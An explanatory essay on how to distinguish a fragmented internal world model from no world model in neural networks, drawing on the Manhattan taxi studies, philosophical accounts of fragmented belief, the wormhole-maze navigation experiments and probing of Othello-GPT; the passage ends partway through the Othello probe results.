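# How to tell a fragmented world model from no world model in a neural network

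## What a world model is, and what having part of one could mean

In research on artificial neural networks, a *world model* is a network's internal representation of the states of some domain and the rules by which they change, which it uses to produce its outputs. The idea is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea from Craik to the present argument over large language models. Engineers do not build a world model into a language model, so the argument is about whether one forms as the network learns to predict text, and if so, how much of one.

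In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. One network found the true shortest route on 97% of its test trips. Yet no single street map fitted the networks' answers, and the maps that the researchers reconstructed from them had streets running in physically impossible directions. These results do not establish that the networks had no map, and at least one of them did have one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that network's internals and found an accurate map of Manhattan, though the network sometimes lost track of its position on it.

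### Prediction, state and transition

A *sequence model* is a network trained to predict the next item, or *token*, in a sequence, such as the next turn on a route or the next move in a game. Most current sequence models are transformers, in which every layer lets each position in the sequence draw on information from earlier positions. A transformer's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, start out random. During training, the network receives the beginning of a sequence and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the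 penalty, then moves on to the next example. To produce a whole route, one repeatedly runs the network and adds a likely next token to the sequence.

In this procedure, the taxi networks received each ride as a start, a destination and a list of turns, without a map. If a world model forms, it has to form in the parameters and in the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each input.

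The *state* of a domain is everything about it at a given moment that affects what can happen next, and a *transition* is a change from one state to another. Vafa and colleagues represent this as a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a function $\delta$ that takes a state $q$ and a token $a$ and returns the next state $\delta(q,a)$, or a special "reject" state if the token is illegal at $q$. For a taxi, the state is the intersection where the car is and its destination. The route already taken isn't part of the state, because any two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination allow the same continuations.

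How would one recognize a stand-in for such states inside a network? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a formal condition. Let $\alpha$ turn a state of the world $w$ into the network's input, let $f_1$ be the first part of the network, which turns input into activations, and let $\varphi$ reduce the world to some simplified picture of it. The network contains a world model if a simple function $g$, for instance a linear one, gets the same picture out of the activations:

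$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

The function $g$ must be simple, because otherwise it could do the whole computation itself, and one could find a world model in nearly anything. For the same reason, they call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the picture directly from the input.

Their condition covers only states and leaves transitions for later work, so it is weaker than the definition at the top. The difference corresponds to the one between the second and third levels of a hierarchy that the computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed and that Melanie Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, using the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorized answers, followed by a map, an orrery (a mechanical model whose planets move), and a simulator that can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. A network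 could have the map without the orrery, which is one sense in which it might have part of a world model.

In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman argues that a representation must be used as one. Someone who could only soak up spilled milk with a map of Toronto, for example, would not be using it as a map. Under Yetman's test, an internal state represents a feature only if it carries information about that feature and the information helps cause the system's behavior toward it, robustly across small changes in conditions. Information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect behavior in this way fails the test.

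Much recent engineering work uses "world model" to mean a system built to generate or simulate an environment. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) sorts such systems by whether they output images, physical states or actions. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the phrase's meaning varies between research communities, and they treat predicting the next state from the current state and an action as its core. Such a system differs from a model that forms inside a predictor without being designed, and may not even contain one. World Labs describes video models whose cities look flawless from a drone but become incoherent when one tries to drive through the streets.

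### A town of two districts

An imaginary town has two halves, Oldtown on the west bank of a river and Newtown on the east bank. Each half is a four-by-four grid of street corners, and one east-west bridge joins them. The town has 32 corners, 49 streets including the bridge, and 992 possible trips from one corner to another. Five networks have each learned from records of rides how to give directions. Each record lists the start, the destination and the turns (north, east, south or west).

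One network has stored whole routes and retrieves the list of turns for a given start and destination. With all 992 routes stored, it is never wrong, but nothing in it represents the corner where the driver is now. If the driver is forced one block off the route, no stored entry applies. This network's world model is *absent*, meaning that its outputs come from stored associations that do not track the state even locally. Li and colleagues give a real example from tic-tac-toe, where a table of move sequences could predict every position perfectly, but they observe that calling such a table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

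Another network has a good map of Oldtown and a good map of Newtown. Its Oldtown map places Newtown due east, over the bridge, but its Newtown map places Oldtown due south. These bearings cannot both be right, because if Newtown is east of Oldtown, Oldtown is west of Newtown. The network handles detours within either district and gets drivers over the river from Oldtown to Newtown, but on the way back it sends them south along the riverbank. It has a *fragmented* world model, meaning two or more partial models that are each coherent within their own range but conflict or fail to combine. A network with both district maps but no record of the bridge would also count, because its maps fail to combine. The fault can be very hard to see from outside. If one ride in fifty crosses the bridge back to Oldtown, a tester who samples ordinary rides will find the network right 98% of the time.

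Suppose instead that a network has one map of the whole town, on which the bridge lands in Newtown one corner too far north. Its directions are consistent whichever way you cross the river, but they are always off by a block in the same way, so anyone who drew the mistaken map could predict every wrong turn. The network has a *wrong* model, which is very different from having no model. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with an accurate map.

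A *coarse* world model is coherent but merges states that the true domain distinguishes. A network might track how far east the driver has gone but not how far north, so that the four corners along each north–south street count as one place and the town becomes a row of eight places. This map is still coherent, because a step east leads to the next place in the row whichever of the four corners the driver started from. It shows that the bridge leaves from Oldtown's easternmost street, but not from which corner. Some coarseness is normal in a model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a world model need only represent what useful prediction and control require. The formal condition of Li and colleagues allows for this, since $\varphi$ may discard any amount of detail about the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that reduces a living room to its own position on a floor plan.

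The last network has the true map and uses it on every trip. Its world model is *unified*, meaning that one model governs the outputs across the whole domain. The misplaced bridge and the row of eight places also each belong to a single map, so unity and accuracy are separate, and a network can be perfectly consistent but wrong.

It is hard to draw a line between a fragmented world model and no world model. If the districts shrink to a few streets each, then to one street, then to a single remembered route, the fragmented model gradually disappears, with no obvious cutoff. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a measure that helps. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a plain list of the data and also predicts better than chance. A map of Oldtown passes easily because its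 24 streets account for 240 trips, while a stored route accounts only for itself. By this measure, understanding comes in degrees, with pure memorization at zero. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems typically fall between memorization and full understanding, with their competence spread over "locally reliable fragments".

Claims to have found such fragments need care. *Thinking in Space* (2024) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini-1.5 Pro watched videos of real spaces and then placed the objects it had seen on a ten-by-ten grid. The distance between two objects counted as correct if it was within one grid unit of the true distance. The model met this standard for 64% of adjacent objects and did much worse as the objects got farther apart. The paper concludes that the model forms "a series of local world models" rather than a unified one. That may be right, but a single imprecise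 map would produce much the same pattern, because longer distances leave more room for error while the tolerance stays at one unit. The model also placed all the objects on one grid, so each drawing is necessarily a consistent layout. Evidence of two conflicting maps would have to come from answers that no single drawing could represent.

A model that learns from local pieces can still learn how they fit together. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simulated city, language models generalized from local descriptions to spatial relations they had not seen, and learned the road network from accounts of trips well enough to plan new routes.

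### Fragmented answers and fragmented machinery

So far "fragmented" has described content, meaning that the system's answers, taken together, do not fit one world. People also use the word to describe mechanism, meaning that the network computes its answers with many separate rules. A network can be fragmented in one sense but not the other. For example, it might have a rule for each of the town's 32 corners, with no part shared between them. If every rule is correct, the joint output fits the true map exactly.

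Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color, so a single picture displays everything it does. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary training by gradient descent. The evolved network comes close to using one component for each regularity in the image. The other is what Kumar and colleagues call *fractured*, meaning that it splits the information behind a single concept into disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts. The two can't be told apart by their outputs, which are the same at every pixel. Changing the weights reveals the difference, because the evolved network can then vary a whole feature of the image while keeping its other regularities. The comparison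 shows that a network's content can be unified even when the machinery producing it is fractured, though this is a toy domain and how far the result carries over to large models is open.

Some fragmentation of mechanism is to be expected in a neural network. Freeborn points out that a network built from the most common kind of artificial neuron computes a patchwork of flat pieces, and shows a small one, with 697 parameters, fitting a smooth landscape this way. The pieces still represent one landscape. So finding that a network works by many local rules cannot by itself show that its content is fragmented, let alone that it has no world model. Quanta Magazine conflates using many local rules with having fragmented content when it describes today's systems as "bags of heuristics", scores of disconnected rules of thumb that do not cohere into a whole. A *heuristic* is a rule that is right in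 many cases and covers only a small part of the domain, and whether a bag of them coheres has to be checked. The Manhattan network that Beckmann and colleagues examined shows the opposite pattern, because it has one good map inside but gives answers that do not fit any map.

### Memory and surface statistics

Every test for a world model has to deal with the possibility that a network performs well by memorizing what *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) calls "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process generating the sequences. In the simplest case, the network has memorized the table of 992 routes. The size of a table alone does not rule out that a modern network has memorized it. Freeborn cites a well-known 2017 experiment in which networks learned to reproduce completely random labels without error, which is possible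 only through memorization.

Testing a network on cases it has not seen rules out only the crude form of surface statistics, in which it recalls stored examples. Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran such a test on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They withheld a quarter of the possible games from training, and the network still erred on only 0.02% of moves. A network can also use surface statistics to handle cases well beyond its stored examples. For example, it might have seen rides from the market to the church but none to the house one block east of the church. It could copy the old route and add one move east. Some critics of language models call this *approximate retrieval*, finding the nearest stored case and adjusting it. Yetman replies that the categories such a system uses to match cases are learned representations, which seems right. But they represent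 features of the input, and a network can represent what routes look like without representing where the driver is.

A system can also perform surprisingly well by relying on correlations. Mitchell describes an image classifier that did well at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them. Vafa and colleagues give a starker example, a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A predictor that gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever moves have been played, will suggest a legal move whenever no column is full. If the columns are a thousand disks high, no column is full in more than 99% of positions.

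High accuracy on familiar cases therefore cannot rule out that a network has no world model, because a table, a set of correlations and a true map can all produce the same answers on those cases. Their answers differ when the correct one depends on the state and similar past sequences point to a wrong one, as when roadwork forces a driver onto a street that no recorded ride to that destination used. A network that only stores routes has none to retrieve there, while a network with separate maps of two districts can still navigate within each district but fails when it has to cross the river between them.

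## How people hold maps and beliefs that do not fit together

People also get around with maps that do not fit together. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis uses himself as an example. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. These beliefs cannot all be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

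Lewis's interest in the case was logical. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If his beliefs had formed a single body that included all its own logical consequences, one muddle about a street would have committed him to believing every sentence there is. It plainly didn't. Some logicians respond to such cases by weakening the logic, so that less follows from a contradiction. Lewis prefers to keep the logic and divide the beliefs. On his account, his beliefs about Princeton came in two overlapping fragments, which came into play in different situations. One fragment, $F_1$, contained the east–west street, the other, $F_2$, contained the north–south railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He believed a sentence $A$ if at least one fragment implied it:

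$$\text{Lewis believed } A \iff F_1 \vdash A \ \text{ or } \ F_2 \vdash A.$$

So he believed each of the three sentences but not all three joined by "and", because neither fragment implied all of them. Once he put the two fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railroad both run northeast–southwest.

Andy Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), uses examples of how Lewis might have behaved to argue that he did have beliefs about how the street and the railroad ran. When someone asks him the way north, Lewis points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the track if he is on the train. To get from either one to the other, he sets off at right angles. A person with no belief about the layout would have to guess or ask, whereas Lewis acts each time like someone with a definite layout in mind.

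Egan also rejects the idea that Lewis had one contradictory map. Lewis acted on one possible layout of Princeton in some places and a different possible layout in others, rather than giving up or choosing directions at random. It is hard to say how anyone would act on a geometrically impossible map, but presumably not like this. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which a person's beliefs are an atlas and the person is guided by different pages at different times.

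### Patterns of action and separate stores

Philosophers disagree about what a fragment is. Robert Stalnaker, Egan, and Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo hold that attributing fragments to people describes a pattern in their behavior that several belief states explain better than any single state could. Egan's example is Lucille, who cannot name the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* but, when asked whether it was Gretl, says that of course it was. Both questions call for the same information, but she can retrieve it only when asked the second. Elga and Rayo would describe her with an *access table*, which lists the information available to her under each condition that might elicit it.

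Those conditions have to include the task as well as the time and place. Stalnaker describes a shrewd chess player who is hopeless at explaining chess. In Egan's version, the player gives friends terrible advice while winning his own game, so one belief state guides his advice and another guides his play at the same time.

Stalnaker also used fragments to address a problem with a standard model of belief. The model represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds they have not ruled out, which implies that everyone believes every logical consequence of their beliefs. Fragments help to explain why real people don't, since a person may never bring the premises together. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that Stalnaker's full strategy for explaining ignorance of logic and mathematics fails, though they grant for the sake of argument that minds are often fragmented.

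The rival account puts the fragments in memory. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, hold that people store beliefs in separate data structures and normally update one structure at a time. Several structures can hold copies of the same belief. If a belief and its negation end up in the same structure, the mind automatically tries to remove the conflict, but it does not check for conflicts between structures. Both accounts share the minimal view, stated in Bendaña's dissertation *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (2024), that people have selective access to their information rather than constant access to all of it.

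One of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's main pieces of evidence is a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the sixth retracted the report. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had read the correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire, such as why it had spread so quickly. Yet over 90% also remembered the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people kept the report and the correction in separate stores, so questions about causes retrieved the report and questions about corrections retrieved the correction. This explanation fits the data, but they devised it after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that its details could be filled in many ways.

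Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer some general principles, which they call speculative. A new environment opens a new store of beliefs, with the environment as its heading, and a later reminder of the place reopens it. If no heading matches, the search moves to a store for some other noticeable feature of the scene, then to a recently used store, then to the largest. The principles can be tested, which counts in their favor. It is harder to settle whether they concern storage at all. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two stores of which only one can be open and one store of which only half can be reached, and they admit they have no idea how to tell poor organization from poor search.

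Inconsistent beliefs may not need fragments of either kind. In Sommer and Lombrozo's *Do Whales Have Hair?*, 500 people each answered three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. When the questions came in that order, 20.5% gave answers that could not all be true, compared with 8% when the general question came first. After seeing their three answers together, people with inconsistent answers were much more likely than those with consistent answers to want to change one. A second study, with 274 people, was designed to separate real inconsistency from misread questions. By the strictest count, 8% gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them, and blamed the answers rather than their reading of the question.

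Sommer and Lombrozo argue that we should expect inconsistency by default, because nobody can check all of their beliefs against each other. Checking pairs would not be enough, since any two of Lewis's three beliefs are compatible and only all three together conflict. A thousand beliefs contain about 166 million trios. On this view, people check only the beliefs that come to mind together. The whale questions are hard to explain if people keep a separate store of beliefs for each topic, because whales, mammals and hair would presumably share a store, and the check within it should have caught the conflict. Shrinking each store to a single statement would avoid the problem, but the stores would then explain nothing. A contradiction between two answers is therefore weak evidence for fragments. Better evidence would be answers that fall into groups, each fitting its own possible world.

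Egan argues that fragmentation is a limitation but can also be useful. If all your beliefs formed one body, errors from an unreliable source that you could not help trusting would spread by inference and misdirect much of what you did. Separate fragments limit the damage, so if a confident stranger misinforms you about Newtown, you can still find your way around Oldtown. Fragments also save effort, since nobody needs to consult everything they know about Baltimore while driving around New Brunswick. This benefit depends on the right fragment being active at the right time. A driver who could recall each city only while in the other would be worse off than one whose beliefs were not fragmented.

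### The danger of unlimited fragments

Enough fragments can fit any behavior. Even the network that has only stored routes would count as having 992 fragments, each active for one trip, so there would be no difference between a fragmented world model and no world model.

In *Against fragmentation*, Aaron Norby raises a version of this objection to philosophers' accounts of belief. Norby's example is a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two are parallel. To predict the directions Magellan will give, one has to know which of his fragments is active. But Norby argues that, in these accounts, calling a fragment active just means that its beliefs are guiding behavior. The law that people act on a belief when its fragment is active then means only that people act on a belief when they act on it. One could repair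 the law by finding out what triggers each belief, but Norby thinks that the triggers would then be enough to predict behavior and the fragments would add nothing.

Egan calls the danger an urgent open question. Elga and Rayo likewise warn that their access tables become mere lists of dispositions if the conditions in them are too specific.

Lewis's case shows how to avoid this. Suppose we ask him on the street, and again on the train, whether Nassau Street runs east–west or north–south and whether the railroad does. His four answers can form $2^4 = 16$ patterns. $F_1$ implies that both run east–west, because it contains the belief that they are parallel, and $F_2$ implies that both run north–south. If Lewis may switch fragments between questions, the two fragments fit all 16 patterns, so no answers could count against them. If he must use a single fragment for both questions in each place,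 only four patterns remain, because he must describe the street and the railroad as parallel each time. If we also state in advance that $F_1$ guides him on the street and $F_2$ on the train, only one pattern remains, and random answers would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching it.

To explain a person's answers by fragmented maps or beliefs, a tester needs each fragment to be coherent and has to state in advance the conditions under which each is active. Coherence lets the tester predict answers the person has not yet given, and the stated conditions make it possible for those predictions to be wrong.

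This also partly answers Norby's complaint that the triggers alone explain the behavior. Knowing that Lewis is on the train doesn't let you predict where he will point unless you also know the map he uses there. Likewise, knowing that a driver is in Newtown lets you predict the directions there only if you also know the map of Newtown.

Norby also objects that fragmented belief is hard to tell from mere acceptance. If someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, I may talk as if the tooth were gold to keep the conversation moving, even though I know it isn't. In some circumstances, then, I act as if I believed it was gold. This objection matters less for attributing a world model than for a theory of belief, because someone who follows a map only for the sake of a game still has that map.

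### Cities out of place and triangles that do not close

Psychologists have tested people's spatial knowledge for conflicts of this kind since the 1970s. In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations* (1978), Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people to indicate from memory the direction from one city to another. In their best-known example, people tended to place Reno northeast of San Diego, although it lies to the northwest. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people work out most directions between cities from the positions of the regions that contain them, rather than storing each direction. San Diego is in California and Reno is in Nevada, which is east of California, so people would conclude that Reno is east of San Diego. People who studied invented maps made similar errors, more often when the relation between two regions conflicted with the relation between the towns inside them.

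Someone with consistent knowledge could still make the Reno error. A single map with Reno drawn too far east would produce it, and so would a coarse model that stored only the positions of states. Evidence of a conflict would be another answer from the same person that no such map allows, such as a correct sketch of California's bent eastern border with both cities in their proper places.

In *Inconsistency in Spatial Knowledge* (1983), Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked people to estimate, from memory, the angles at which three streets met. The streets formed a triangle, so the angles should have added up to 180 degrees. People's estimates for all three corners leaned toward 90 degrees, which made the total too large. Stretching or shifting a flat map can't explain this, because the angles of any triangle on it still add up to 180. But the inconsistency might arise when people report the angles.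 Someone whose map is consistent and has three 60-degree corners will report a total of 210 if they round each corner toward 90 and say 70.

### The wormhole maze

The strongest evidence comes from *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017). In earlier studies, people's typical errors in estimating directions in ordinary environments ranged from 20 to 100 degrees, but an imprecise map could explain these errors. Warren and colleagues therefore built a maze that no flat map could represent correctly and studied what people learned by walking through it.

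Warren and colleagues wanted to decide between two theories of spatial memory. In the strong form of the *cognitive map* theory, the brain assigns every known place a position in one coordinate system. In the *cognitive graph* theory, people remember a network of places and the paths between them, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each turn. A person with only this labelled graph, as they call it, can still take a shortcut by adding up the steps of a known path. For example, a place three blocks east and four blocks north is five blocks away in a straight line. Different paths between the same two places can give different sums in a graph but not on a map, so the graph fits on a flat map only if the steps around every loop add up to zero. A weaker possibility is a graph without lengths or angles, which would let people follow known routes but not work out shortcuts.

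An earlier study, *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014), made it unlikely that people simply store routes. After people had freely explored a maze, the routes and detours they took most often were ones they had not traveled while learning. When two paths had the same connections, people also tended to choose the shorter one, which a graph without lengths cannot explain.

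In the wormhole study, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and walked around a large room while seeing a hedge maze. The maze was 11 meters on a side and contained a home position and eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase. For half of the participants, it also contained two invisible portals. Walking through a portal rotated the visible maze 90 degrees around the walker and moved them 6 or 10 meters within it, while their body stayed in the same place in the room. The views on either side matched, so nothing appeared to jump. Participants explored for eight minutes, then practiced walking from home to each object along direct paths without portals. This practice gave each object one position in the room, which participants could have used to build a map.

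Thirty-nine people completed the first experiment. Another 13, split about evenly between the two mazes, failed to learn the objects in time, so the results describe fairly good navigators. People needed about as many practice trials per object to learn the impossible maze, which had wormholes, as the normal one (1.77 and 1.61). About half of each group then walked from one object to another inside the maze. Those in the wormhole maze made no errors and took the shorter route through a wormhole on 84% of the relevant trials, which cut their average walk to 6.4 meters, compared with 12.3 in the normal maze.

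The other participants took shortcuts. They walked to a starting object, the hedges vanished, and they had to walk straight to where they remembered the target. They missed the true direction by an average of 4 degrees in the normal maze and 37 degrees in the wormhole maze, where they veered toward the target's location as implied by the portal route. A person relying entirely on that route would have missed by 45 degrees. A list of stored routes would not have helped once the hedges were gone, so these participants had some representation of where things were.

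Their shortcuts were also inconsistent in opposite directions. The direction you walk from the cactus to the bookcase should be exactly opposite to the direction you walk back. People's directions were within 9 degrees of opposite in the normal maze, but off by 75 degrees in the wormhole maze. They could walk from home to an object without error and then, starting from somewhere else, head for a spot meters away from it.

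A second experiment, with 11 people and 72 trials each, tested for the same effect within individuals. From one starting point, each person took shortcuts to an object near a portal and to its neighbors on either side. In 66% of the 44 sets of shortcuts, the object near the portal had switched order with a neighbor. Nobody in the first experiment reported a spatial anomaly, and only one person in the second did, mentioning "wrinkles". When asked to draw the maze, participants in the first experiment produced ordinary-looking maps without crossing paths, although the wormhole maze cannot be drawn that way. Someone who saw only the drawings would have concluded that these people had a single consistent map.

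The wormhole maze is consistent in its places and moves, since each portal always leads to the same corridor. Participants learned this structure well, but their knowledge of distances and directions did not fit together. So one person can have a good, unified model of which places lead to which and an inconsistent model of where those places are in the same maze. Whether a tester finds a unified model depends on which features of the state they test.

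### Replies in defense of the map

Warren and colleagues report that their data favor the graph over the map by a factor of more than 100. But the map in that comparison was an accurate one, which predicted no bias. In *Metric information in cognitive maps*, Baumann and Mallot (2023) tested a distorted map instead. They started with the labelled graph of the wormhole maze and found the positions on a flat plane that best fit its lengths and angles. No flat map can represent the maze correctly, but this one predicted people's shortcuts as well as the graph did. A map also has practical advantages, because one can read a shortcut directly off the coordinates and combine information from different sources in one place.

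People could have a single map, perhaps a distorted one, and still take shortcuts that fail to reverse, because they also have to line the map up with the room. The direction someone walks is the direction on the map plus the angle they have turned the map through. If the portals leave people with the map turned one way at the cactus and another way at the bookcase, their shortcuts between the two will not reverse. The Manhattan network can similarly lose its place on a good map. For people, the shortcut data alone do not show whether they are misaligning a single map or have no single map.

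In other impossible environments, people seem to revert to ordinary geometry. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, tested 64 people, half of them in a pair of virtual rooms that could not exist. Each room was 4.1 meters long, but the two together took up only 7.2 meters, so they overlapped by a meter. Participants learned where eight objects were, judged the directions between them, and arranged them on a plan. People in the impossible rooms fell back on a possible layout, with the two rooms side by side and no overlap. McAvan and McNamara also describe a study by Du and colleagues in which people walked a virtual hallway that should have crossed itself. They then pointed back to the start as if they had stretched or shrunk parts of the hallway until it no longer crossed itself.

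These results conflict with the wormhole study less than they may seem to. Shrinking each of the overlapping rooms by about 12% would make the layout possible, and that is well within the errors people make anyway. No adjustment that small can account for the wormhole's jump of 10 meters and a quarter turn. People might keep a single map as long as a modest distortion can make it consistent, and act on conflicting local information when it can't. *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment*, Kim and Doeller's study of people walking on a virtual sphere, similarly proposes that people flexibly combine flat maps of small areas to cover a large one. This is close to the network with a map of each district.

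People can also fall back on stored associations. McAvan and McNamara describe a study in which Muryy and Glennerster compared mazes with zero, one and three portals. Distance best predicted people's choices in the maze without portals. In the other two, people tended to repeat turns that had worked before, and they relied on remembered choices more with three portals than with one. The same person may therefore use a map in one place and something more like a table of remembered choices in another.

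Researchers still disagree about whether people's spatial knowledge is structured as a map or a graph. Ericson and Warren (2020), in *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, had different groups learn three mazes with different geometric properties, and again favored the graph. But both sides agree that people who explore a maze learn something about its layout and use it to do things they have never done before.

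### Using a standard that people fail

Global consistency can't be the test for whether a system has any world model. If all of a system's answers had to fit a single map, the people in the wormhole maze would fail and be classed with a table of stored routes, even though they found their way without error and crossed an empty floor in a systematic direction. Most of us would probably reject the test before accepting that these people knew nothing about the layout. A demand for complete coherence has the same problem in the standards that philosophers have proposed for attributing beliefs to language models.

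Human failures do not show that an inconsistent network has a fragmented model, since a table with errors in it also contradicts itself. It is reasonable to credit Lewis with a fragmented model because his answers form two coherent groups and we can predict where each will appear. We need the same evidence to credit a network with one.

The wormhole maze is also an imperfect comparison, because its participants learned a world that no flat map could represent correctly. People in the normal maze were accurate on average. The taxi networks learned from an actual city, which has a consistent map, so their inconsistency is more surprising and needs a different explanation. Moar and Bower's finding about street corners is a closer human parallel, though the effect was smaller and may come partly from how people report angles.

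Consistency is still worth measuring because it shows how far one can rely on a system in situations where no one has tried it. A driver who knows that the directions in Oldtown and Newtown come from conflicting maps knows to be careful on the bridge. One can also treat unity as a goal. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022), Elga and Rayo argue that rationality requires ordinary people to put some thought into unifying their fragments, where the effort is worth it, but does not require them to achieve complete unity.

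## Reading the state out of a network and editing it

A researcher can record every activation in an artificial network, change any of them, and let the network continue from there. The usual tool for reading activations is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a feature of the state from them. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the state. To test whether the network uses that information, the researcher can make an *intervention*, which is an edit to the activations, and check whether the outputs change as the edited state would require.

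### Training a probe and checking it

Suppose we want to know whether a network that gives directions in the two-district town tracks how far east the driver is. We freeze the network's parameters and run it on many rides. At every turn, we save one layer's activations, perhaps 512 numbers, along with the driver's true column on the grid. We then train a classifier on four-fifths of these pairs to predict the column from the activations, and count its errors on the remaining fifth.

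The simplest classifier is a *linear probe*. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activation by a weight specific to that answer and adds up the products. It then picks the answer with the highest total. A *nonlinear probe* is a small network with a hidden layer of units between the activations and the answer, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't.

The function $g$ in the formal condition for a world model has to be simple because the probe is also trained. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

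One safeguard is to train the same probe on an untrained network with random parameters. Its activations carry traces of the input but nothing learned, so the probe's score measures how well it can do without anything a network has learned. Another is to compare with the raw input, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require before calling a model "learned". For example, simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding geography in a language model's activations might show only that the network has preserved this information.

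Hewitt and Liang's own safeguard is the *control task*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so that "the" might always count as a plural noun. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between the two scores:

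$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy tells us little about ELMo, because it did almost as well on the control task's meaningless labels. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real task nearly unchanged, at 97.2%.

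When a probe has low selectivity, we cannot tell whether it relied on the relevant structure or on something spurious, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

### A network that plays Othello

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Two black and two white discs start in the center, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs flip to the player's color. A player with no legal move passes.

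A filled square never becomes empty again, but its disc can change color many times. To work out which moves are legal, a player needs the current colors, and those depend on the history of the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, in order, with no information about the board's layout, the pieces' colors or the rules. On games outside its training set, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on roughly 112,000 human championship games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

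They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on 11.3% of squares at the first layer and 1.7% at the seventh, or about one square per board. On an untrained network they stayed at about 26%, or about seventeen squares per board. For the championship network the lowest error was 9.4%, or six squares per board.

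Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form. The nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might therefore have computed the board, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises again. The untrained baseline only partly resolves this doubt, because training might have arranged the moves so that a probe could easily compute the board even if the network never did.

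About 53% of the squares in the test positions were empty, so a probe that knew exactly which squares were empty and guessed the color of the others at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The linear probes did about as poorly, with errors on 20% to 23%. From this result alone, one could reasonably have concluded that Othello-GPT had a coarse world model, which tracked whether a square was filled but didn't distinguish black from white. Such a model would have been a very modest achievement because, apart from the four in the center, the filled squares are just those already named in the list of moves.

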